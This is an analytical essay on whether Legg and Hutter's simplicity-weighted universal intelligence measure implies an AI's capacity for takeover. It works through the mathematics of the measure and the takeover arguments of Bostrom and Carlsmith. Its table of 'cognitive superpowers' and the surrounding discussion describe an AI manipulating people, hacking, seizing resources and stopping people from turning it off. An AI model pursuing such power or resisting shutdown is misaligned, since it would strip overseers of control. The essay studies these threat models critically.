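# Universal intelligence and real-world capability: does a high score on a simplicity-weighted measure imply the power to take over?

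## What is universal intelligence, and what does a takeover argument need from it?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence meant to apply to any system, whether a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine that nobody has built yet. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one informal sentence, which equates intelligence with an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically to get a single number, Υ (upsilon). This number adds up an agent's expected success over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could calculate, giving simpler environments more weight.

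The definition matters outside computer science because arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely heavily on the word "intelligence". One common argument concludes that machines could take control from people because they will become much more intelligent than people. Critics object that the word changes meaning during the argument. Defining intelligence as Υ seems to solve this problem, since a formula means the same thing wherever it appears. It is much less clear whether a high Υ would give a machine the power to take over.

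### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Both may involve chance, so formally an agent (written π) gives a probability for each possible next action, and an environment (written μ) gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

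Legg and Hutter illustrate this with their Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is $0 or $1. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. The best policy is therefore to always guess 1, which wins an average of 50 cents a round. But if each coin lands heads more than two times in three, two heads is the most likely result, and an agent that keeps a tally and switches to guessing 2 will overtake one that keeps guessing 1. To do well with any pair of coins, an agent has to learn which kind it is facing,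 and Legg and Hutter want to measure this adaptability.

Nobody explains the rules to the agent. Legg and Hutter convey the goal through reward, which is how people train animals. They considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered stating it in language, but that would exclude anything that cannot follow speech, including dogs and cats. Because the agent learns the goal through reward, the goal is part of the environment. If the same two coins paid out for wrong guesses, they would formally make up a second environment, even though the coins would behave the same way. In an earlier and shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter conceded that a more accurate picture would have a third part, a goal system that reads the state of the world and hands out the reward. They folded it into the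 environment for simplicity. As a result, "a wide range of environments" also means a wide range of goals.

Comparing agents requires a total reward for each environment. The usual method in AI multiplies later rewards by a fixed factor for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead admit only environments that give at most 1 in total reward, however long they run. The value V(π, μ) is then the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. The Two Coins Game as described can exceed this limit, since a lucky player could collect dollars forever. It stays within the limit if a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first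 round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing 1 then has a value of 1/2, always guessing 2 has a value of 1/4, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3.

### The formula, term by term

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" includes every environment that stays within the payout limit and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Games of chance qualify because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss, even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, based on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

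They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of coin-toss results almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to name a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs being measured. Changing the reference machine shifts every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even that can change which of two agents scores higher.

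An environment with complexity K(μ) then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Putting the parts together gives

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. In words: take an environment, work out how much reward the agent can expect to earn there, multiply by the environment's weight, do the same for every other environment, and add up the results. The reference machine reads programs in a format in which no complete program forms the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1 as well.

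The weight depends on the length of the environment's description, which does not always match how hard the environment is. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a complex structure that takes a long program to describe, but that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Deep Blue has a high value in the environment "chess". But the rules of chess take many bits to write down, so that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. Its Υ is therefore very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and picks the best-looking action nine times out of ten. This program learns simple regularities in a great many environments, so it scores higher.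 Legg and Hutter count this in favour of their definition, since they set out to measure generality. It also suggests a problem for the takeover argument, because nobody would expect the higher-scoring program to be able to persuade anyone of anything.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It uses the simplicity weights as its starting beliefs about which environment it is in. Averaging all the environments with those weights gives a single probabilistic environment, the universal mixture (ξ), and AIXI is the agent that does best in it. At each step it shifts its beliefs towards the environments that fit the history so far, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Υ uses the same weights, so no agent can score higher. No computer could run AIXI. Nor can any computer calculate Υ exactly,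 because no program can find K in general.

Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. They call such agents "extremely powerful and general". "Powerful" here describes performance across a mathematical set of environments, though it is easy to read more into the word.

### The takeover argument and its shifting word

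Stripped down, the argument that makes people want a fixed definition has three steps:

1. AI systems will become far more intelligent than people.
2. An AI that much more intelligent than people could take control from them.
3. So people are at risk of losing control.

The second step, the takeover premise, usually rests on an analogy with our own species. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, not to special muscles or teeth. Bostrom (2016) extended the analogy to machines in a book of the same name, first published in 2014. He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could likewise come to depend more on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence than on humans themselves.

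The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that reasoning of this kind uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The version they examine has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It is meant to rule out the idea that a very intelligent machine would also be good. Müller and Cannon say the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning what humans have, and more of it. Bostrom, for example, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". They say the second premise is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, and they put Legg and Hutter's definition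 in this category. They accept each premise in its own sense, but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If it always means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so an intellect that surpasses people in every area should be able to do the same. If it always means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because machines with superhuman instrumental skill already exist and threaten nobody. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human but has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance,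 that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that would not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In the scenarios that worry people, all of the machine's reasoning serves its current goal, including its reasoning about whether to change that goal. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, but it would judge the claim false if it ranks outcomes only by games won. Häggström allows that the reply is less secure if objective moral truths exist. The reply still looks sound against the narrow charge that the argument switches between meanings of intelligence, and it leaves the argument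 with a single notion of intelligence, the one in Legg and Hutter's sentence.

AlphaZero is still a problem for the takeover argument, because it is very good at reaching a goal and yet harmless. Häggström's answer works only for a machine whose instrumental skill covers a wide range of environments, so it depends on what "wide range" means. Υ defines this exactly. It gives a low score to anything that can only play board games, and it favours no particular goal, since goals come with the environments. Its meaning also stays the same from one step of an argument to the next. These features make it tempting to use in such arguments. For example, a 2010 paper by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman on why superintelligence need not be benevolent, which Müller and Cannon discuss, used AIXI as its general model of intelligent behaviour.

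If "intelligence" means Υ throughout, the first step is that AI systems will reach a Υ far above any person's, and the second is that an AI with such a Υ could take control. The term no longer changes meaning between the steps, but the takeover premise is now a claim about a particular weighted sum. The comparison with gorillas no longer supports that premise, because nobody has shown that people's advantage over gorillas is a higher Υ. In 2007, Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person's Υ is all that high compared with that of some machine-learning algorithms, because the human brain is so specialised for processing input from human senses. If any algorithm of that time did have a higher Υ than people, it was no threat to them.

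Some philosophers doubt that a single number could measure intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, including the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, treat Υ as a clear case of the single-quantity view, which they call realism. They connect this view to the fear of superintelligence, since machines that keep moving up a single scale will at some point pass us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that intelligence has to do with achieving many goals in many environments, but deny that the goals and environments can be weighted into one score in a non-arbitrary way. For every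 formula that produces a score, they argue, another is about as plausible and produces a very different one. This criticism doesn't affect Υ as mathematics, but anyone who uses Υ in the takeover premise has to show that its weighting, out of all the possible ones, tracks the abilities a takeover would require.

### What a takeover would take

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI would not need all six at the start, since it could use some to acquire others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself social skills.

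Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, sets a lower bar. An AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples overlap a good deal with Bostrom's six:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Closest of Carlsmith's tasks |
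|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Scientific research |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Hacking |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | Scientific research, engineering |
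| Economic productivity | Earning the money to pay for the rest | Business strategy |

Skill at such tasks is only the first of Carlsmith's conditions. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, meets the second condition but not the third, because it plans with a model that covers only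 the game of Go.

Carlsmith says that the three conditions err on the side of including systems that might not be very threatening. The report uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, rather than success at achieving objectives. This makes the premise vaguer than Υ would, but it includes the abilities that matter for a takeover from the start.

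### The objection and its two gaps

None of these abilities appears in the formula for Υ. Hacking a bank, winning over a general and running a company all happen in one very complicated environment, the world of people and physical objects, and an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity. An agent might therefore earn most of the available score in environments with very short programs and still be very bad at everything in the table. If so, an AI could be far more intelligent than people in Legg and Hutter's sense and pose no threat of a takeover.

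The objection is that there is a gap between the score and real-world capability, meaning the ability to get results in the physical and social world, chiefly by planning, persuading people and acquiring resources. A defender of the argument could argue either that a high score entails this capability, so that no agent could have the score without it, or only that a high score makes it more likely. The first claim needs a proof. The second depends partly on what sorts of agents people actually build, since a mathematically possible agent with a high score and no real-world capability matters little if nobody would ever build it.

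An agent can be good at the tasks in the table without having much power. Carlsmith uses "power" for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, and notes that how much power a given skill brings can change dramatically as society and technology change. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, accuses Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith, who takes the risk of a takeover seriously, gives a similar example: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate.

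## How much of the score comes from simple environments?

Υ is the sum, over all environments, of the agent's value in each environment, V(π, μ), multiplied by that environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1, so no environment can add more than its weight to the score. Two agents that do equally well everywhere except μ therefore differ in score by at most 2^(−K(μ)), even if one collects all the reward in μ and the other collects none.

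For an environment of 100 bits, that limit is about 10^(−30), and for one of 1,000 bits it is about 10^(−301). A computer uses about 1,000 bits just to store a twenty-word sentence. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify the world of people and physical objects, but if it is near 1,000, complete mastery of that world would affect an agent's score only at around the 300th decimal place.

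A toy case shows how simplicity weighting affects rankings. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Agent A scores 0.9 in each of the two simpler ones and 0 in the third. Agent B scores 0.8 in each of the two simpler ones and a perfect 1 in the third.

| Environment | Weight | A's value | B's value | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
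| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1125 | 0.1000 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0281 | 0.0250 |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00000095 |
| Total | | | | 0.1406 | 0.1250 |

A ranks higher, though it fails completely in the complex environment. Even a lead of seven millionths of a point in each simple environment would have been enough. If the complex environment took 1,000 bits instead of 20, a lead in the 301st decimal place could decide the ranking.

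A's lead is 1/64 and a 20-bit environment weighs 2^(−20), so B could catch up by succeeding in 16,384 different 20-bit environments where A fails. The combined effect of complex environments on the score therefore depends on how many there are, as well as on the bound for each one.

### Deep Blue and the table-learner

Legg and Hutter's own comparison works the same way. In it, the chess computer Deep Blue scores below a program that only tabulates which actions have led to reward. They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that chess takes 1,000 bits to specify. Even if Deep Blue never lost a game, chess could then add no more than 10^(−301) to its score. Suppose also that the table-learner does better than Deep Blue by 0.1 in a single 20-bit environment. That adds about 10^(−7) to the difference between their scores, which is 10^294 times as much as chess could add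 to Deep Blue's.

The table-learner is very limited because it uses only its latest observation and considers only the next reward. Legg and Hutter describe a simple environment where it fails. The agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. An agent that alternates earns every reward, while one that chooses at random earns half. The table-learner cannot learn to alternate because its table does not relate each action to the one before, but a version that keeps statistics on the last two steps can.

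That version fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. An agent resting at the bottom gets a small reward in every cycle. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and gets sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. Although rewards halve with each cycle, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two cycles. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. Legg and Hutter's next agent adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, so it learns to climb.

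Each of these agents has a higher Υ than the one before, and all of them score higher than Deep Blue. Remembering one more step, or looking one step further ahead, helps in many environments with short programs. Deep Blue searches much further ahead than any of them, but only in chess.

Legg and Hutter suggested that one could approximate Υ by working through the environment programs from shortest to longest, because the shortest account for by far the largest part of the total. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis by Halmes (2013), criticizes the measure for giving the simplest problems a very high weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, also objects that an agent's Υ is "almost completely determined" by how it does in environments with a complexity of 100 or below, even though almost all environments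 are more complex than that.

For environments taken one at a time, this is plainly right. For environments taken together, it is much less clear.

### The combined weight of complex environments

No complete program forms the beginning of another, and this rule keeps the weights of all programs from adding up to more than 1. Without it, every string of bits could be a complete program. The 2^n programs of n bits would then have a combined weight of 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1, so programs of a million bits would count for as much as programs of ten bits, and the weights would add up to infinity. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a survey of the field's basic results, proves the limit of 1 by matching each program with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. A program of n bits takes up an interval of length 2^(−n). Since no program begins another, the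 intervals never overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1.

The share of strings of a given length that are complete programs must therefore fall as the length grows, but it falls slowly. Under the rule, a program has to mark where it ends, so it must in effect encode its own length. Encoding the number n takes K(n) bits, which leaves about n − K(n) bits free to vary. So about 2^(n−K(n)) objects have a complexity of n or less. Those near the top of that range each have a weight of about 2^(−n), and their combined weight is about 2^(−K(n)).

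This is a standard result. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, proves a careful version, which holds for a narrow band of complexities just above n but not always for n itself. The band is needed because on some reference machines every complexity is an even number, so odd values have no weight.

The difference between 2^(−n) and 2^(−K(n)) is enormous, because it takes very few bits to announce even a large number. One method spends about log₂ n bits on the binary digits of n and another 2 log₂ log₂ n bits on how many digits there are. For n = 1,000 that comes to about 17 bits. The method may not be the shortest, so it gives a lower limit for the combined weight:

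| Complexity n | One environment | All those near n, at least | All those beyond n, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−30) | 1/4,400 | 1/7 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−301) | 1/100,000 | 1/10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−301,030) | 1/400,000,000 | 1/20 |

The figures in the last two columns hold only up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine, but the trend is the same for any reference machine. Raising the complexity from a thousand bits to a million makes the weight of a single environment vastly smaller, but only halves the lower bound on the combined weight of all more complex environments.

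More efficient ways of announcing n raise these limits, and no limit that a program can calculate is the best possible. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (Vovk, 2026) proves that the remaining weight shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. If f(n) is a computable rate that falls to zero, its square root also falls to zero, but more slowly: when f(n) is 0.0001, √f(n) is still 0.01. There is a computable probability distribution over the whole numbers that gives the numbers above n a total probability of √f(n). The simplicity weights never drop below some fixed fraction, c, of any computable distribution, so the numbers above n have a combined simplicity weight of at least c√f(n). The ratio of this weight to f(n) is at least c/√f(n), which grows without limit. A second lemma extends the result from numbers larger than n to objects with complexity greater than n, again up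 to a constant factor.

In one sense, simple environments must "almost completely determine" an agent's score. The weights have a finite total, so for any margin of error there is some complexity beyond which all the remaining environments together weigh less than that margin. But no program can compute this cut-off for every margin, because that would give the sum of the weights a computable rate of convergence, and it has none. To reduce the remaining weight to about 2^(−m), the cut-off has to be close to the largest number that an m-bit program can print. This is called a busy beaver number, and as m increases it eventually outgrows every computable function. Legg and Hutter's plan of testing from short programs to long ones would therefore never come with a computable guarantee of how much of the score was still missing.

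The definition of Υ gives 100 bits no special status, and it allows reference machines with very different constant factors. If a machine's constant factor is one in a billion, environments above 100 bits may hardly affect the score. If the factor is close to 1, they could have a tenth of the total weight or more.

The slow decline assumes that the reference machine can run the programs of any other machine of its kind with a fixed number of extra bits. Vovk also uses a slightly different weighting, which agrees with 2^(−K) up to a constant factor. More importantly, the result counts program indices. Legg and Hutter number the programs for environments and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its index. Different indices can stand for the same environment, so a large count of indices does not by itself show that there are many environments.

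We can close this gap by reducing the payouts in the Two Coins Game to stay within the limit of 1 and engraving a visible serial number on the coins. Each serial number makes a formally different environment. The environment's complexity is within a constant of the serial number's, because one short program can run the game for any given number, and running the environment's program reveals the number. So there are as many of these environments at each level of complexity as there are numbers, up to a constant factor, and their combined weight shrinks just as slowly.

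### What fills the extra bits

The coins also show why the slow decline does little to help the measure. An agent that can play the original game can play every engraved version by ignoring the engraving, so even a version with a very complex serial number tests only the ability to guess how many heads will come up. Yet these versions alone make up a fixed share of the weight on environments above any given complexity.

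The same engraving could go on the pieces of any other game. The engraved versions of a game, summed over all serial numbers, have the same total weight as the game itself, up to a constant factor. So the versions of a 10-bit game outweigh those of a 1,000-bit game by a factor of roughly 2^990, as the original games do. Even among environments padded until they count as complex, those built from simple environments get more weight.

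Deep Blue would gain little from chess-like environments even though there must be a huge number of them, because their combined weight is also tiny. Suppose the programs for a family of environments all contain the rules of chess, in the sense that one fixed procedure can extract the rules from each program. The family's combined weight is then at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the rules. This is because feeding random bits to the reference machine until it has read a complete program, and then applying the procedure to that program, produces the rules with a probability at least as large as the family's combined weight. No such method can produce the rules with a probability greater than a constant times 2^(−K). If the rules take 1,000 bits, the bound of about 10^(−301) for a single environment therefore also applies to the whole family, up to a constant factor.

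The argument applies to any specific structure. Skill or knowledge that helps only in environments containing one particular 1,000-bit structure can add almost nothing to Υ, however many such environments there are. A general skill, such as keeping track of a long history, can add more because it may help with countless different structures, and the small gains from each add up.

A complex environment can also be a poor test of ability. Legg and Hutter describe a complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward. It adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it cannot affect their ranking. An environment that gives reward only for entering a random 500-bit code, and never reveals the code, is also a poor test, because every agent without the code built in gets almost no reward.

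Even when extra bits affect the reward, an agent may need little more than rote learning. For example, a panel might have 500 numbered lamps and two buttons. One lamp lights up in each cycle, and a list of 500 coin tosses, made in advance, determines which button is rewarded for each lamp. The list almost certainly has a complexity of around 500 bits or more, so the environment has a weight of at most about 10^(−150). Once Legg and Hutter's table-learner had tried both buttons for every lamp, it would press the right one 95% of the time, because it chooses at random one time in ten and half of those choices would be correct. If the environment spread its rewards over enough cycles, the table-learner would earn about 95% of the available reward.

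Vovk's main theorem suggests that such cases are typical. A string of 1,000 coin tosses has high complexity, but it is a random member of the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which is very easy to describe. Vovk shows that, by weight, nearly all highly complex objects are like this. Some objects with complexity near n are not random members of any set describable in n/10 bits, but their share of the weight at that level shrinks roughly like 2^(−n/10). An environment picked at random in proportion to weight from those with complexity near 1,000 bits will almost certainly have a short general description, and the rest of its program will be random detail.

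Accidental detail can still matter to the agent, as it does with the lamps and may in the real world. Vovk suggests, in what he calls a "very speculative interpretation", that the complex objects physical processes produce are also random members of simple sets. The shape of a coastline and the vocabulary of a language are accidents in this sense, and an agent that wanted to ship goods or persuade people would need to know them. So the theorem supports the claim that most of the extra bits are noise, in the sense of having no pattern, but it does not show that they are irrelevant to reward. The example of the engraved coins shows only that a fixed share of the weight goes to environments where the extra bits are irrelevant, and nobody has calculated the total share.

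Much of the weight also belongs to environments whose shortest programs are extremely long. For any computable function f, a fixed share of the weight on environments of more than n bits belongs to environments of more than f(n) bits. If f(n) is 2^n, for example, some fixed share of the weight beyond 1,000 bits belongs to environments of more than 2^1,000 bits. Their shortest programs have more bits than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write one down or run it as a test. This weight counts towards Υ like any other, but it is hard to see what it could have to do with an agent's prospects on Earth.

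### The program lengths in an actual sample

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test and measured how long the programs for its environments tend to be. As their reference machine they used BF, a minimal programming language with eight one-character instructions, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They generated programs by drawing random symbols until they drew an end marker. Longer programs are less likely to come up this way, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight.

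They generated 200,000 usable programs in this way. Almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but programs of 20 symbols or more were still a significant part of the total. This suggests that short programs have much of the weight, but far from all of it.

The lengths are in symbols, however, and the 100 in the claim about Υ is in bits. Each symbol is one of nine instructions or an end marker, so it takes a little over three bits. A program of 10 symbols is therefore about 33 bits long, and one of 20 symbols is about 66. A program reaches 100 bits only at around 30 symbols, so many of the longer programs in the sample would still count as simple.

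An environment that is simple in this sense can still be hard for a person to follow. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of the environments and found that those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, but by 30 symbols many "seemed quite incomprehensible". This is evidence that Υ does not consist mostly of trivial puzzles. But an environment can be baffling without testing any of the skills that a takeover would require. For example, a short jumble of instructions for moving along a tape and changing its symbols doesn't test persuasion, because it contains no people.

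The sample is only a rough guide to the weights in Υ. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long or that did not both read input and write output. The second rule probably removed short programs more often than long ones, since a program of three or four symbols has little room for both instructions. A program's length is also only an upper limit on the complexity of its environment, because a shorter program may produce the same environment. Legg and Veness point out that they never know the complexity itself. Both the second rule and the use of program length make the environments look more complex than they would under the weights in Υ.

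The end marker has the opposite effect, giving extremely long programs less weight in the test than they have in the definition. It has the same chance of coming up at every symbol, so the number of programs falls exponentially with length. The combined weight in Υ falls more slowly than any computable rate, including this one. That slow decline requires a fixed overhead for running another machine's program, but in BF with an end marker the overhead grows with each symbol. The difference would hardly have mattered in practice, since no sample of 200,000 could reach the far end of the distribution.

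Legg and Veness also used a sampling method that tests more programs of the kinds where an agent's results vary most, then corrects for the imbalance. When they applied it to one of their learning agents, the share of tested programs with 10 symbols or fewer dropped from almost 40% to 20%, and most of the testing moved to programs of 20 to 40 symbols. The longer programs evidently caused most of the uncertainty about that agent's score. They may not have contributed most of the score itself, or most of the differences between agents, because results can vary widely from one program to the next and still average out to much the same for every agent.

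## Is weighting by simplicity justified, given the world we live in?

The infinitely many environments in Υ cannot all have the same weight, but that alone does not favour simple ones. Someone could list the environments in any order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1 even if the list begins with a million very complex environments. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) noted that a finite total forces the weights towards zero as complexity goes to infinity, but the decline can start at any level of complexity. Legg and Hutter therefore need another reason to give simple environments more weight, and they appeal to Occam's razor.

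### Occam's razor as part of intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an agent that does not know which environment it is in. It has only its past observations, which many environments could have produced. To predict what comes next, it has to choose among hypotheses that fit those observations equally well. Legg and Hutter say that people generally regard Occam's razor as the rational way to choose.

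Intelligence tests reward the use of Occam's razor. A typical question asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule that the kth number is 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* makes the same point with a longer formula that gives 250. Any number could come next, because (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4) is zero for the first four numbers and 24 for the fifth, so adding a multiple of it to 2k changes only what follows the 8. The examiner marks 10 as correct because its rule is the simplest. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of intelligence, even though definitions seldom mention it.

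They also describe a game in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. After a few experiments, an intelligent player will settle on yes. But in the 13th round the questioner will shoot the player for saying yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

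Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". They want to measure whether an agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, so they need a set of tests in which Occam's razor works on average. Simplicity weighting provides this because a program for the game with the gun needs everything in the plain game plus an instruction about round 13, so it is longer and gets less weight. If the version with the gun had most of the weight, the dim player could score higher than the observant one.

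### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment can be very easy. Their example is a complex environment that always gives the full reward. An agent there may never learn to predict what it will see, but doing nothing is still a perfect strategy. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, and the solution here is simple. The example is their reply to the view that intelligence is the ability to cope with complexity, and that a test should therefore concentrate on complex environments.

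Universal intelligence weights environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment. An agent trying to work out which environment it is in compares descriptions of the possibilities, and a description can be long even if the best strategy is short. Weighting by difficulty alone would also make the total infinite. Infinitely many environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, and differ only in what the agent sees. They are all equally easy, so they would all get the same weight.

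Legg and Hutter's definitions of complexity and difficulty don't account for computation time. An agent could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, and a program that does this is not much longer than the rules. Chess is therefore not very difficult by their definition, although no computer could ever finish the search. Chess is hard for actual players because they have to move before they have looked at everything. Most planning in the physical world is hard for the same reason.

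### The "no free lunch" theorem

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, if all problems are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). For example, if an algorithm has to predict the next bit of a string, and every string of a given length is equally likely, then after any beginning, half of the possible strings continue with 0 and half with 1. Every predictor is then right half the time, including one that always bets against the pattern so far. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if all sequences of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no evidence about whether tomorrow's sky will be blue or green.

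Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which Υ does not use. They acknowledge that some other theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

Hibbard showed why the unequal weights matter by building a finite version of the measure. The environments are machines with a limited number of internal states, and all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. If no machine can ever return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. The proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward they give for one action in one state. Neither machine has been in that state before, so the agent's history is the same in both and doesn't help it predict the reward. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

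Many weightings would do that, however, and the theorem is no reason to prefer one of them. Wolpert stresses that showing the real distribution of problems to be uneven is not enough to justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithms tie again when we average over all possible distributions. An algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it will actually meet. Wolpert expresses this match as a sum over all problems of each problem's probability times a number that describes how the algorithm does on it. Υ has the same form. It measures how well an agent fits the simplicity weights, and it predicts success somewhere else only if the problems there have a similar distribution.

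Hutter and others have tried to justify the simplicity weights. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that a simplicity-weighted distribution gives some algorithms an advantage without favouring any particular class of problems. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), general learning is possible if we assume only that the environment has some structure, without saying what kind.

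Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, goes further and gives a conditional proof of Occam's razor. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program, up to some very large length. Suppose two programs fit everything observed so far, one 100 bits long and the other 110, and consider all strings of 1,000 bits. The computer ignores whatever comes after the end of a program, so 2^900 of these strings run the shorter program and only 2^890 run the longer one. We are therefore 1,024 times as likely to be in the universe of the shorter program.

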